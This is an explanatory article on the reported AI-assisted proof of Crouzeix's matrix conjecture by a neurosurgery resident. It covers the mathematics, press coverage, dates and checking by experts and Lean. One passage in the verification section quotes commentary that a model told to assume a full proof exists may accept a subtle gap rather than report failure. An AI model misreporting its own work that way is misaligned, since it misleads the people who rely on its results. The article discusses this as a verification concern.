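# How mathematicians and the press received the AI-assisted proof of Crouzeix's conjecture by a neurosurgery resident

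## What did Jin Shanmu prove, and how did it come about?

Crouzeix's conjecture sets a limit on how large a matrix can become when one applies a polynomial to it. Matrices are tables of numbers that scientists and engineers use to describe things such as vibrations, flows and networks. The French mathematician Michel Crouzeix proposed the conjecture in 2004, and for 22 years specialists could prove it only in weaker forms or for particular kinds of matrix. On 27 July 2026 Jin Shanmu, a neurosurgery resident in Beijing with no specialised training in mathematics, posted a proof of the full statement. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol had found the key argument in a run of about sixteen hours.

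### The statement

A square matrix A with n rows and n columns turns a vector x, which is a list of n numbers, into another vector, Ax. Ax usually differs from x in length and direction. The largest factor by which A stretches any vector is the spectral norm of A, written ‖A‖. For certain vectors, A only multiplies x by a number, which is called an eigenvalue of A. The entries and eigenvalues of A may be complex numbers, so one can draw the eigenvalues as points in a plane.

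Since one can multiply a square matrix by itself, one can also put it into a polynomial. If p(z) = z² + 3z + 5, then p(A) = A² + 3A + 5I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Computing p(A) may be impractical for a matrix with a million rows, but often one only needs to know that ‖p(A)‖ is not too large. The aim is to bound ‖p(A)‖ using the values of |p(z)| at suitable points z, which are quick to compute.

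For a normal matrix (one that commutes with its conjugate transpose, as every real symmetric matrix does), ‖p(A)‖ is exactly the largest value of |p| at an eigenvalue. For other matrices ‖p(A)‖ can be much larger than that, and Crouzeix used a larger set, the numerical range W(A). This is the set of all numbers x*Ax, where x is a vector of length 1 and x* is its conjugate transpose (the same entries written as a row, with the sign of each imaginary part reversed). According to Weisstein's entry *Numerical Range* in the online reference work MathWorld, W(A) is a convex region that includes its own edge and contains every eigenvalue, and for a normal matrix it is the smallest convex region that contains them all.

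Crouzeix conjectured that for every square matrix A and every polynomial p,

‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)|, where z runs over W(A).

The constant 2 does not depend on the size of the matrix or the degree of the polynomial. Specialists also state the conjecture in terms of spectral sets. A region is a K-spectral set for A if, for every polynomial p, the norm of p(A) is at most K times the maximum of |p| on the region. The conjecture is that the numerical range W(A) is always a 2-spectral set, which explains the title of the paper containing the proof, *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* (Jin, 2026).

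A 2×2 matrix is enough to show why the constant is 2. Let A be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let p(z) = z, so that p(A) = A. This matrix sends the vector (a, b) to (b, 0). It never lengthens a vector, and it sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), so its norm is 1. Applying it twice gives zero, so its only eigenvalue is 0. Since |p| is 0 at that eigenvalue and no multiple of 0 is as large as 1, the values of |p| at the eigenvalues can't bound the norm of p(A).

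For x = (a, b) with |a|² + |b|² = 1, x*Ax is b times the complex conjugate of a. Its modulus |a||b| is at most 1/2, with equality when |a| = |b|, and varying a and b gives every point of the disc of radius 1/2 around 0, so W(A) is that disc. The maximum of |z| on W(A) is 1/2, while the norm of A is 1, twice as much. Jin and Weisstein, the latter in *Crouzeix's Conjecture*, both point out that any constant below 2 would therefore fail for this matrix.

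The factor 2 is a worst case. For the same matrix and p(z) = 1 + z, the norm of p(A) is about 1.618 and the maximum of |p| on the disc is 1.5, a ratio of about 1.08. For p(z) = z, the inequality is easy to prove for every matrix. Any matrix A can be written as H + iK, where H and K are Hermitian, meaning that each equals its own conjugate transpose. The norm of H is the largest real part, in absolute value, of any point in W(A), and the norm of K is the largest imaginary part. Neither can exceed the largest |z| in W(A), so ‖A‖ is at most twice that. The conjecture is that no polynomial, of any degree, needs a larger factor than p(z) = z does.

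The elementary argument fails when applied to p(A) in place of A because the numerical range of p(A) can extend beyond the largest value of |p| on W(A). Jin's paper gives the exact limit on this excess, a quarter. Even with that limit, the elementary argument would only give a constant of 2.5, and proving the limit requires the theorem.

### Why numerical analysts wanted it

Numerical analysts study the methods by which computers solve problems approximately, and many of those methods replace a difficult function of a matrix by an easier one. The exponential of a matrix, for instance, describes how a linear system evolves in time. To approximate f(A), one looks for a polynomial or a quotient of polynomials s that lies close to f, and calculates s(A). Jin's theorem covers such functions as well as polynomials, provided that they are holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) near W(A).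 Applied to the difference f − s, it gives

‖f(A) − s(A)‖ ≤ 2 · max |f(z) − s(z)|, where z runs over W(A).

Mathematicians can bound the error in a huge matrix by measuring how closely one ordinary function approximates another on a region of the plane.

The same step matters for solving large systems of linear equations Ax = b. Krylov methods use A only to multiply vectors. They compute b, Ab, A²b and so on, and combine these into an approximate solution. One of the most common is GMRES, the generalised minimal residual method. The residual is the amount by which the approximate solution still misses b. If GMRES starts from zero, the residual after k steps is p(A)b, where p is chosen to make the residual as small as possible among polynomials of degree at most k with p(0) = 1. By Crouzeix's inequality, the size of the residual relative to b is at most twice the smallest maximum of |p| on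 W(A) among these polynomials. This bound is not useful if W(A) contains 0, because p(0) = 1 then keeps the maximum at 1 or above. Otherwise, it can give a rate of convergence from the shape of W(A).

NetEase (网易), in *困扰数学圈22年的难题，居然被协和实习医生解决了？* (2026), one of the first Chinese reports on the proof, called the inequality decisive for the analysis of GMRES and Krylov methods. That description fits the inequality but not the 2026 improvement, because analysts had already had the same bounds with a slightly larger constant for years. If each further step of GMRES halves the smallest achievable maximum, starting from 1, then after ten steps the constant 2 guarantees a residual of at most 2/1024, or 0.20 per cent. The previous best constant, about 2.414, guaranteed 0.24 per cent, a difference of roughly a quarter of one step. The proof added the exact constant, which had seemed clear but which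 nobody had been able to prove.

### From 11.08 to 2

Before Crouzeix proposed his conjecture, work by Okubo and Ando from 1975 already gave the factor 2 whenever the numerical range W(A) is a disc, as Lorist and Schwenninger note in *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture* (2026). In 1999 Delyon and Delyon showed that W(A) is always a K-spectral set for some K, but *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* (2026) recounts that their K depended on the geometry of W(A) and so could be large for some shapes. In 2004 Crouzeix proved the 2 by 2 case with the constant 2 and proposed the same constant for matrices of all sizes.

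In 2007 Crouzeix proved that a single constant, 11.08, works for every matrix of every size. Ten years later Crouzeix and Palencia lowered it to 1 + √2, about 2.414, with a much simpler argument.

The universal constant stayed at 1 + √2 until Jin's preprint. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), in *中国医生用GPT-5.6破解22年数学难题，Crouzeix本人确认正确* (2026), reported that there was no substantial progress after 2017, which is accurate for the universal constant but unfair to other work on the conjecture. Specialists proved the factor 2 for further families of matrices, including certain 3 by 3 matrices with an elliptical numerical range. Malman and three colleagues showed that for each fixed shape of numerical range, some constant smaller than 1 + √2 is enough. They also constructed thin quadrilaterals for which their improved bounds approach 1 + √2, so their method did not produce a smaller constant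 for all matrices. Computer searches found ratios up to 2 but none above it.

Jin's theorem lowers the constant from 1 + √2 to 2, and the 2 by 2 example shows that no smaller constant works. The result holds for matrices of every size and, by a standard reduction, for bounded operators on Hilbert spaces, which are the infinite-dimensional counterparts of matrices. Emiel Lorist of Delft University of Technology and Felix Schwenninger of the University of Twente soon posted a different, shorter proof. Schwenninger told ter Denge in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem* that Crouzeix and others had filled in important parts of the puzzle, and "we only put in the final piece". Qinyu Luo of the Chinese internet company ByteDance gave two more proofs in *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* (2026).

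Jin's theorem does not cover the complete version of the conjecture, a stronger statement in which the polynomial may have matrices as coefficients and the constant is still 2. Lorist and Schwenninger observed that neither their proof nor Jin's extends to it directly, and Jin's August text lists it as an open problem. OpenAI proved the complete version in two preprints dated 23 and 26 September 2026, both cited in *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* (2026).

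### Jin and the model

Jin Shanmu (金山木) is a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and postdoctoral researcher at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Phoenix gives the fullest account of his background, much of it from the user-edited encyclopaedia Baidu Baike. Jin studied geology at Peking University and moved to clinical medicine in 2020 through Peking Union Medical College's "4+4" pilot programme, in which four years of medical training follow a four-year degree in another subject. He began his postdoctoral post in neurosurgery in 2024.

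Jin Shanmu's formal mathematics ended with the basic courses that science undergraduates take. He taught himself everything beyond that, as he wrote in an email quoted by NetEase. This is consistent with Yicai Global (2026), which describes him as having "no formal training in advanced mathematics". That does not mean he had no training at all, since basic university courses commonly include matrices and eigenvalues, though seldom the numerical range.

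Jin came to Crouzeix's conjecture through his medical research on transcranial ultrasound, which sends sound waves through the skull. The bone's complicated structure led him to matrix analysis, and while teaching himself the subject he came across the conjecture, whose brevity and geometric character appealed to him. This is Jin's own account, which reached the press through his correspondence with the mathematicians Alex Townsend of Cornell University and Anne Greenbaum of the University of Washington.

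Jin used GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model (a system that learns from large quantities of text to produce text, including mathematical argument). OpenAI opened it fully to the public on 10 July 2026. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026), in *Scientific American*, reports that the company timed a demonstration to the release, a proof by the model of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than half a century. Jin adapted the prompt from that proof and gave it to the model in ChatGPT Work, a mode for long tasks. The model then worked autonomously, without further human input, for about sixteen hours, according to Townsend and Greenbaum's account, as summarised in Washington University in St. Louis' *What Does the AI Proof of Crouzeix’s Conjecture Mean for Research Mathematics?*

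Jin posted the result as a preprint, a paper shared before peer review. He also put the prompt, the successive manuscripts and a version of the proof in Lean into an open repository. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Townsend, Greenbaum and Crouzeix each read the manuscript and found it correct.

### The dates

The sources agree on the order of events but not on all the dates. NetEase reports that the proof appeared on 30 July, when Townsend supposedly opened the preprint server arXiv and found the problem solved. But Jin had used another server, Preprints.org, and Lorist and Schwenninger say they already knew of the paper on 28 July. They and Weisstein both date the first version to 27 July. Washington University in St. Louis and Phoenix put the second proof eight days after the first, and Weisstein dates the second to 4 August, which also fits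 27 July. 30 July may just be the day Townsend saw the paper.

The run almost certainly took place between 10 and 27 July, because Jin's prompt drew on the one used for OpenAI's demonstration. The proof was therefore posted at most seventeen days after the model's public release.

Townsend and Greenbaum told the story in *The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture*, an essay for *SIAM News*, the newspaper of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Weisstein dates the essay to 15 August, but NetEase was drawing on their account on the morning of the 13th, so some version of the essay must have been circulating by then.

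| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the general public | Howlett |
| 25–26 July | Lorist and Schwenninger use GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to explore proof strategies, before they know of Jin's work | Lorist and Schwenninger |
| 27 July | Jin posts the first version of the preprint | Weisstein |
| 4 August | Lorist and Schwenninger post the second proof | Weisstein |
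| 7 August | The fourth version of Jin's preprint appears | Jin |
| 13 August | NetEase carries a long report in Chinese | NetEase |
| 14 August | Yicai Global, the *South China Morning Post* and Phoenix report the proof | Phoenix, Yicai Global |
| 15 August | Date of the Townsend and Greenbaum essay | Weisstein |
| 28 August | Luo's paper with two further proofs appears | Luo |
| 23 and 26 September | OpenAI dates its two preprints on the complete version | *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* |

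## How was the proof checked?

According to NetEase, Alex Townsend had asked ChatGPT several hundred times over the previous year to prove Crouzeix's conjecture when he found Jin's paper online on 30 July. Some of ChatGPT's answers had gaps in their logic, and others got stuck at one crucial intermediate step, so he had good reason to expect another failed proof. Two weeks later, an essay in which he and Anne Greenbaum judged Jin's proof correct was already circulating. NetEase's details need some caution. It names GPT-5.6 as the model, but Townsend can't have used it for a whole year because OpenAI only released it in July 2026. It also places him at the University of Washington, which is Greenbaum's university and not his.

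### The emails and the three readers

Townsend and Greenbaum disclosed in their essay that they had exchanged emails with Jin, and Phoenix credits the essay with making the result widely known. The parts of the emails that reached the press were mostly Jin's account of his education and how he had come across the problem. This account helped explain where the paper came from, but it could not show whether the proof was right, which people could judge without knowing anything about the author.

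Townsend, Greenbaum and Crouzeix all found the manuscript correct, and Weisstein describes their checks as independent. Yicai Global words Crouzeix's conclusion slightly more cautiously, reporting that he "has checked the proof thoroughly and believes" the manuscript is correct. None of these reports describes how the three checked the proof or which version of the paper each of them had.

Few readers were better qualified than Crouzeix and Greenbaum, who knew the earlier methods and their limits. *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* cites 45 works, and Crouzeix is an author of twelve of them and Greenbaum of nine.

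The paper was also easier to check than the age of the problem suggests. Most of its ingredients are classical. Jin takes an integral formula from work of the 1990s, proves a standard fact about matrix-valued functions in a few lines, and ends with two routine limits. The core of the argument is one new theorem, and its proof consists of matrix algebra and geometric series. A note at the end of the paper identifies the equations in which the model's idea enters, so a specialist could go straight to them. Some of the steps are within reach of a school pupil. For the constant 2, one of them rests on the identity

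1 / ((1 − x/2)(1 − x/4)) = 2/(1 − x/2) − 1/(1 − x/4),

which one can confirm by multiplying out.

Special cases are more dangerous because a proof can look complete without them. For example, an argument may assume that all the eigenvalues of a matrix are different and fail when two are equal. Jin's text proves the bound for matrices with distinct eigenvalues, then extends it to every other matrix by treating that matrix as a limit of these. It also explains why the central calculation still works when some of the chosen points coincide or an eigenvalue is zero.

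The model had already done some checking during the run. According to Washington University in St. Louis, Jin's prompt required it to search candidate arguments for gaps, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions and false intermediate claims. But the prompt also told the model to assume that the conjecture was true and had a full proof. A persistent system given that instruction may accept a subtle gap rather than report failure, according to the university's commentary. The internal audits probably improved the result, but they could not replace an outside reader because the same model produced and checked the arguments.

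In August, the public knew Crouzeix's verdict only at second hand. He and Greenbaum stated it themselves on 24 September in *Update to: Spectral sets* (Crouzeix and Greenbaum, 2026). They write that the numerical range is "now known" to be a 2-spectral set, citing both Jin's paper and the second proof, by Lorist and Schwenninger. They also prove a more general theorem in under two pages. Applied to a convex region around W(A), the theorem gives a constant of 2, and shrinking the region to W(A) gives Crouzeix's inequality. Crouzeix has thus published a proof of his own conjecture, but it adapts Lorist and Schwenninger's method, so it supports the conjecture without testing Jin's argument. They disclose at the end that Greenbaum used ChatGPT 5.6 Pro in many aspects of the work.

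### What the Lean proof adds

Jin's public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub contains the prompt, the manuscripts, a proof in Lean 4 and a report on the axioms that the proof uses, according to Phoenix.

To write a proof in Lean, an author states the definitions and the theorem, then supplies every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, results already proved and a few axioms. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. This makes Lean well suited to AI-generated mathematics, where the usual worry is a fluent argument with a gap. Lean rejects a proof with a gap unless the author has explicitly marked the gap.

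Authors sometimes leave unproved assumptions in a Lean proof. They can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean provisionally accepts the step and issues a warning. They can also declare a new axiom, and Lean allows this even if the axiom is the statement they need to prove. In a project with many files, a reader might overlook either of these.

An axiom audit brings them to light. Lean has a command that lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those that enter through earlier results. A missing step appears in the list as an axiom of its own. An ordinary proof should depend on at most three standard ones:

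- propositional extensionality, which treats two statements as equal if each implies the other;
- quotient soundness, which makes equivalent objects equal once one has grouped them into classes;
- choice, which allows one to pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

Mathematicians use all three routinely, mostly without noticing.

The formal proof of Sendov's conjecture, a comparable project from the same summer, shows what such an audit involves. The conjecture says that if all the zeros of a polynomial of degree at least 2 lie in the disc of radius 1 around 0, then within distance 1 of each zero there is a point where the derivative vanishes. *Sendov's conjecture in Lean*, the proof's entry in the public index of Lean packages, Reservoir, states that the main results depend only on the three standard axioms. It also describes a script that prints the axioms and looks for forbidden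 shortcuts. One of these is a command that makes Lean accept the output of compiled code, so that the proof would rely on much more software than Lean's small kernel. Phoenix mentions an audit report for Jin's proof but does not give its findings.

### Is the formal statement the conjecture?

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to judge whether that statement is Crouzeix's conjecture.

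For example, suppose the formal definition of W(A), the set of numbers x*Ax for vectors x of length 1, mistakenly used vectors of length at most 1. Whenever W(A) does not contain 0, the region would grow to include 0 and everything between 0 and W(A). The maximum of |p| could be larger on this region, so the theorem would be weaker than Crouzeix's inequality, but Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

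The norm needs the same care, because mathematicians measure the size of a matrix in several ways. If the formal statement used the largest absolute value among the entries, it would again be too weak, since that number is never greater than the spectral norm and is often smaller. Using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared absolute values of all the entries, would make the statement too strong. For the 5 by 5 identity matrix and the constant polynomial 1, this norm is √5, about 2.24, while the conjectured bound would be 2, so the statement would be false and could not be proved. A successful check therefore rules out most mistakes that make the statement too strong, and a human reader should look mainly for those that make it too weak. The most obvious sign would be an extra hypothesis. Jin's central theorem, for example, assumes an auxiliary matrix with distinct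 eigenvalues, and the final formal statement must not retain that assumption.

Such mistakes happen often enough for Lean users to plan for them, as three projects in Reservoir show. *Formal Conjectures*, a shared collection of conjectures written in Lean, invites contributors to correct "misformalisations". A formal proof in mathematical physics has separate checks for its axioms and for whether passages quoted from the paper match their source. In *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for theorem-proving systems, people write the trusted statements in advance and software then compares each submitted proof with them, so whoever supplies the proof can't alter the statement, even by accident.

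Comparing the formal statement with Crouzeix's conjecture takes much less work than reading the proof, because the conjecture needs only the definitions of a complex matrix, a polynomial, the spectral norm and the numerical range, which all fit on a page. Neither Phoenix nor Washington University in St. Louis reports that anyone outside the project had made this comparison or rerun the code, though Jin's repository allows anyone to do both.

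### Reading, machine checking and further proofs

Expert review and Lean tend to catch different errors. Greenbaum or Crouzeix would immediately notice a wrong definition of the numerical range, which Lean cannot detect. Lean checks every step with the same rigor, whereas an expert who has followed many correct steps may read the next one too quickly. An error would go undetected only if both checks missed it. A Lean proof does not certify the English paper, because the two may differ in their details, but the expert readers examined the paper itself.

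The public learns little from either method unless people with the right knowledge take part. Townsend and Greenbaum expect more major contributions from outside the profession, "even if the burden of verification continues to fall largely on experts". The blogger Jason Kottke quotes this passage from their essay.

Eight days after Jin's paper appeared, Lorist and Schwenninger posted a different proof, which would still have established the theorem if Jin's had turned out to contain a fatal gap. The August version of Jin's paper does not cite theirs. Jin, Lorist and Schwenninger had all used GPT-5.6, so the two proofs were not produced entirely independently. This matters much less for written proofs than it would for two opinions from the same model, because a reader can check each proof without trusting its origin.

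Later results gave further support. In September, OpenAI proved the complete version of the conjecture, which includes the original inequality as the case where the coefficients are ordinary numbers. The same month, *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* settled a more abstract conjecture by Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford, who had already shown that it implies Crouzeix's. That paper uses a lemma from Lorist and Schwenninger, so it is not an entirely independent confirmation. It also credits Jin with an important special case of the abstract conjecture, so it uses more of his manuscript than the main theorem.

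Jin's August paper and the September paper by Crouzeix and Greenbaum may offer the most telling comparison, because both also cover regions other than the numerical range. If neither A nor its inverse stretches any vector by more than a factor R, both papers obtain the constant 2 for the ring between the circles of radius 1/R and R, down from Crouzeix and Greenbaum's 2019 bound of 1 + √2. If instead the numerical ranges of A and its inverse lie within distance R of 0, both obtain 4, while the older bounds were at least 6. The two papers use different arguments, so a serious mistake in either method could well have made these results disagree.

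### Four versions and no journal

Jin posted four versions of the paper between 27 July and 7 August. *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three*, from November, cites version 4.

In the acknowledgements of the August text, Jin thanks Elijah Winners for suggesting a simplification in the proof of the central theorem. The argument works in a basis in which the matrix f(B) is diagonal, and repeated eigenvalues cause trouble there. They can arise even when B has none. For example, if B has the eigenvalues 1 and −1 and f(z) = z², then f(B) has the eigenvalue 1 twice. Jin now takes the basis from B, whose eigenvalues are all different, so repeated eigenvalues of f(B) no longer matter. Jin does not describe the change as correcting a mistake. Neither the press reports nor Crouzeix and Greenbaum's paper mentions an error in any version, and readers can trace the other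 changes through the manuscripts in the repository.

No journal had accepted the paper by late November 2026. Its page on Preprints.org still carried the label "not peer-reviewed", and the November paper cites it as a preprint. Refereeing in mathematics commonly takes many months, so this is not a sign of doubt. Specialists had been building on the theorem since August.

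## What was the missing idea, and why had specialists not found it?

Jin's proof and the one by Lorist and Schwenninger share one new idea, which is to use all the powers f, f², f³ and so on of a function at once. The best earlier argument used f alone and reached only the constant 1 + √2. The old and new arguments all begin with the same integral, which Delyon and Delyon introduced in 1999.

### Positive weights and a companion function

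Let Ω be a convex region with a smooth edge, slightly larger than W(A), and let f be a function with |f| ≤ 1 on Ω. Cauchy's integral formula, a standard result of complex analysis, gives f(A) as a weighted sum (strictly, an integral) of the values of f along the edge. The weight at each edge point σ is a matrix, a multiple of the inverse of σI − A. These weights can be large and nearly cancel each other, so adding up their norms gives a poor bound on the norm of f(A).

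Delyon and Delyon added to each weight its own conjugate transpose. The new weights are positive semidefinite, meaning they are Hermitian matrices X with x*Xx ≥ 0 for every vector x. This follows because Ω is convex and contains W(A). Ω lies on one side of its tangent line at σ, so every number x*Ax in W(A) lies on that side too, which makes the weight at σ positive semidefinite. Specialists call the resulting integral the double-layer potential, a name from the physics of charged surfaces.

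The new weights add up to 2I. If some non-negative numbers add up to 2, and one uses them to weight values of modulus at most 1, the total has modulus at most 2. The same is true of positive semidefinite matrices, so the weighted sum of the values of f has norm at most 2. Because of the added transposes, however, this sum is no longer f(A). It is f(A) + g(A)*, where g is a second function on Ω, the companion of f, and so

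‖f(A) + g(A)*‖ ≤ 2.

If Ω is a disc around 0, then g is a constant, the complex conjugate of f(0). When f(0) = 0, g vanishes and the inequality is already the one Crouzeix wanted. For other shapes g is usually a complicated function, and the difficulty is getting from a bound on f(A) + g(A)* to a bound on f(A). In 2007 Crouzeix did this directly, using a long calculation to show that ‖g(A)‖ is at most 9.08. Adding the bound of 2 on ‖f(A) + g(A)*‖ gave him a bound of 11.08 on ‖f(A)‖.

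### Why the 2017 argument stopped at 1 + √2

Crouzeix and Palencia brought in one more fact: when Ω is convex, |g| ≤ 1 on Ω as well. Ransford and Schwenninger (2017), in *Remarks on the Crouzeix–Palencia proof*, then cut the rest of the argument to a few lines. Let K be the best constant for A and Ω, the largest value that ‖f(A)‖ takes among functions with |f| ≤ 1 on Ω. Write F for f(A) and G for g(A). Multiplying out shows that

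F F* F F* = F (F + G*)* F F* − (F G F) F*.

The left side has norm ‖F‖⁴. In the first term on the right, the bracket has norm at most 2 and each of the three other factors has norm at most K, which makes 2K³. In the second term, FGF is the matrix that one gets by applying the function f·g·f to A. This function has modulus at most 1 on Ω, so ‖FGF‖ ≤ K by the definition of K, and the last factor contributes another K. If one chooses f so that ‖F‖ equals K, or comes as close to it as one likes, the result is

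K⁴ ≤ 2K³ + K².

Dividing by K² gives K² ≤ 2K + 1, and therefore K ≤ 1 + √2.

Without the final K² the same calculation would give K ≤ 2, so the whole excess of 0.414 comes from the term with FGF. The argument allows this term its largest possible norm and assumes that it adds to the first term in the most harmful way. Lorist and Schwenninger put the loss into a single number. Take f and a unit vector x for which ‖f(A)x‖ = K, and let m₁ be the real part of x*GFx. Then

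K ≤ 1 + √(1 − m₁).

The facts known in 2017 show only that m₁ ≥ −1, which again gives the constant 1 + √2. If m₁ could never be negative, the constant would be 2. Several papers from 2020 onwards studied m₁, and one of them, in 2026, showed that it is never negative for 2 by 2 matrices when the region is W(A) itself. But m₁ is negative for some 3 by 3 matrices, so nobody could have proved the full conjecture by showing that m₁ is never negative.

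Ransford and Schwenninger had already shown that rearranging the terms would not help either. They used the matrix T with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Their region was two separate discs of radius 1/4 around the eigenvalues, and their f was equal to 1 on the disc around 1 and −1 on the disc around 0. Then f(T) has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), and its norm is 1 + √2. With g = −f as the companion, both inequalities hold, since |g| ≤ 1 and f(T) + g(T)* has norm 2. They also found a suitable g for every other f on this region. The example does not contradict Crouzeix's conjecture, because W(T) is convex and can't fit inside two separate discs. But any proof that relies only on these two inequalities would also apply to the example, so it can't reach a constant below 1 + √2.

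They also noticed that the companion of the constant function 1 is −1 in the example, whereas for a convex region it is 1. They asked whether requiring the companion of 1 to be 1 would bring the constant down to 2, and pointed out that, if so, Crouzeix's conjecture would follow. For f = 1, the sum f(T) + g(T)* is the total of all the weights. It should be 2I but is 0 in the example, so the example's inequalities cannot come from positive weights. The 2017 lemma uses the norm of the weighted sum but not the positivity of the weights. *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* confirmed in September 2026 that the answer to their question is yes, with a proof that first recovers the positivity from the condition on 1.

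### Jin's proof

In the August text of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin works with a matrix B that is close to A and has distinct eigenvalues. Jin sets T = f(B) and aims to show that ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

He begins by applying the positive weights to a whole family of functions. For each complex number w with |w| < 1, let

c(w) = (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) = 1 + 2wf + 2w²f² + 2w³f³ + …

This contains every power of f, and its real part is never negative on Ω. Let H(w) be half the weighted sum of its values along the edge. Since the weights are positive semidefinite, the Hermitian part of H(w) is positive semidefinite too. Each power fⁿ has its own companion gₙ, and so

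H(w) = (I + wT + w²T² + …) + (w g₁(B)* + w² g₂(B)* + …).

The first bracket contains the matrix T that Jin wants to bound. The second contains all the companions, about which he knows very little. Earlier authors had estimated the companion, which weakened the bound each time, but Jin's proof removes all the companions exactly.

To do this he changes coordinates. Let S be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of B, and let M = S*S, the table of inner products between them. T has the same eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are values of f, so none has modulus above 1. In S*H(w)S, the second bracket becomes a diagonal matrix times M. The only unknowns left are n ordinary functions ψ₁(w), …, ψₙ(w), one for each row, all equal to 0 at w = 0.

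The sampling comes next. A function H whose Hermitian part is positive semidefinite throughout the disc |w| < 1 satisfies a stronger, joint inequality. For any points w₀, …, wₙ in the disc and any vectors v₀, …, vₙ,

Σ vᵢ* (H(wᵢ) + H(wⱼ)*) vⱼ / (1 − wᵢ w̄ⱼ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs i, j and the bar marks the complex conjugate. This is a standard fact about what analysts call the Herglotz kernel, and it leaves the choice of points and vectors entirely free. Most choices would leave the unknown functions in the sum.

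Jin's paper takes, for each eigenvalue λᵢ, the point wᵢ = λ̄ᵢ/2 and a vector whose only non-zero entry is a number uᵢ in position i. Each of these vectors picks out a single row, so only the n numbers ψᵢ(λ̄ᵢ/2) now appear. The sample also includes the point w₀ = 0 with a vector v that is still open. In the total, each unknown number ψᵢ(λ̄ᵢ/2) has as a factor the i-th entry of Mv + Pu, where P is the matrix with entries

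Pᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / (1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4).

Choosing v = −M⁻¹Pu makes Mv + Pu zero, and every unknown drops out, whatever its value. In a statement at the end of the paper, Jin credits ChatGPT with the idea of sampling at half the conjugate eigenvalues and with the extra point at 0 that produces the cancellation. Kottke quotes a passage in which Townsend and Greenbaum write of an AI system contributing "the decisive idea".

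What remains involves only T. In orthonormal coordinates, P and a second matrix Q are the sums

P = I + T*T/4 + (T²)*T²/16 + …

Q = I + T*T/2 + (T²)*T²/4 + …

With Y = Q − P, the inequality becomes the requirement that

4Y − YP − PY is positive semidefinite.

In their essay, Townsend and Greenbaum call the result of the sampling a "surprisingly simple positivity condition", according to Washington University in St. Louis. The condition gives the constant 2 in a few lines. Let e be a unit eigenvector of P with eigenvalue α, and let y = e*Ye. Testing the condition on e gives 4y − 2αy ≥ 0, or 2(2 − α)y ≥ 0. Comparing the two series term by term shows that y ≥ α − 1. If α is greater than 1, then y is positive, and the condition forces α ≤ 2. So no eigenvalue of P exceeds 2. Since P is the sum of I, T*T/4 and other positive semidefinite terms, T*T/4 can't exceed I, and therefore ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

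A simple example is the matrix T with rows (0, t) and (0, 0), whose norm is t. Its square is zero, so the series stop after two terms and P is diagonal with entries 1 and 1 + t²/4. The second entry can be at most 2, so t can be at most 2. At t = 2, every inequality in the argument becomes an equality.

The factor 1/2 in the sample points looks like a lucky guess, but a range of other factors would have worked nearly as well. Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen (2026), in *The Complete Crouzeix Conjecture in Dimension Three and the Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford conjecture*, give a version of the estimate with a free parameter τ between 0 and 1 in place of 1/2. It reads

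I + τ²T*T + τ⁴(T²)*T² + … ≤ I/(1 − τ),

in the sense that the difference is positive semidefinite. The first two terms alone give ‖T‖² ≤ 1/(τ(1 − τ)). The right side is smallest at τ = 1/2, where it equals 4. At τ = 1/3 it is 4.5, for a constant of about 2.12, and any τ between roughly 0.22 and 0.78 beats 1 + √2. So anyone who had thought of sampling in this way would have broken the 2017 record even with a clumsy choice of points, and would then have found 2 by adjusting one number. Specialists had not narrowly missed the right value. They had not tried the method.

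### The proof by Lorist and Schwenninger

Lorist and Schwenninger use the same weights and powers, but they keep the companions and show that these have too small an effect to break the proof. Their paper is about five pages long.

The central idea is a dilation, which represents an operator as part of a simpler one on a larger space. Let V be an isometry, which maps vectors into the larger space without changing their length. Let Q (not Jin's Q) be a contraction on the larger space, an operator that never lengthens a vector. The adjoint V* maps vectors back to the original space, also without lengthening them. If Tⁿ = 2V*QⁿV for every n ≥ 1, then T has a 2-dilation. The norm of T is at most 2, because the factor 2 is the only part of the formula that can lengthen a vector. Okubo and Ando's theorem on discs concerns operators of this kind.

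The double-layer potential almost provides such a dilation for T = f(A). The larger space consists of functions on the edge of Ω whose values are vectors. V spreads a vector x along the edge, multiplying it at each point by the square root of half the weight there. This preserves length because the weights add up to 2I. Q multiplies by the value of f at each point, and is a contraction because |f| ≤ 1. Then 2V*QⁿV is the weighted sum of the values of fⁿ, which means that

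2V*QⁿV = Tⁿ + gₙ(A)*.

The companions gₙ(A), which we write as Eₙ, are therefore the errors by which the dilation fails. The Eₙ commute with T because both come from applying functions to the same matrix A. Their norms also stay below a single bound for all n, because no power of f has modulus above 1. Under these two conditions, ‖T‖ is still at most 2 by Lorist and Schwenninger's perturbation lemma, however large the bound is.

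They prove the lemma by contradiction. Suppose that ‖T‖ = κ with κ > 2, let x be a unit vector that T stretches by the factor κ, and let mₙ be the real part of x*EₙTⁿx. For n = 1 this is the number m₁ whose sign had caused so much trouble. Let d be the length of the vector Q*VTx − κVx. Short calculations then give

m₁ ≤ −κ(κ − 2) − d²/κ

and, for every n,

mₙ₊₁ ≤ κmₙ + d²/(κ(κ − 1)).
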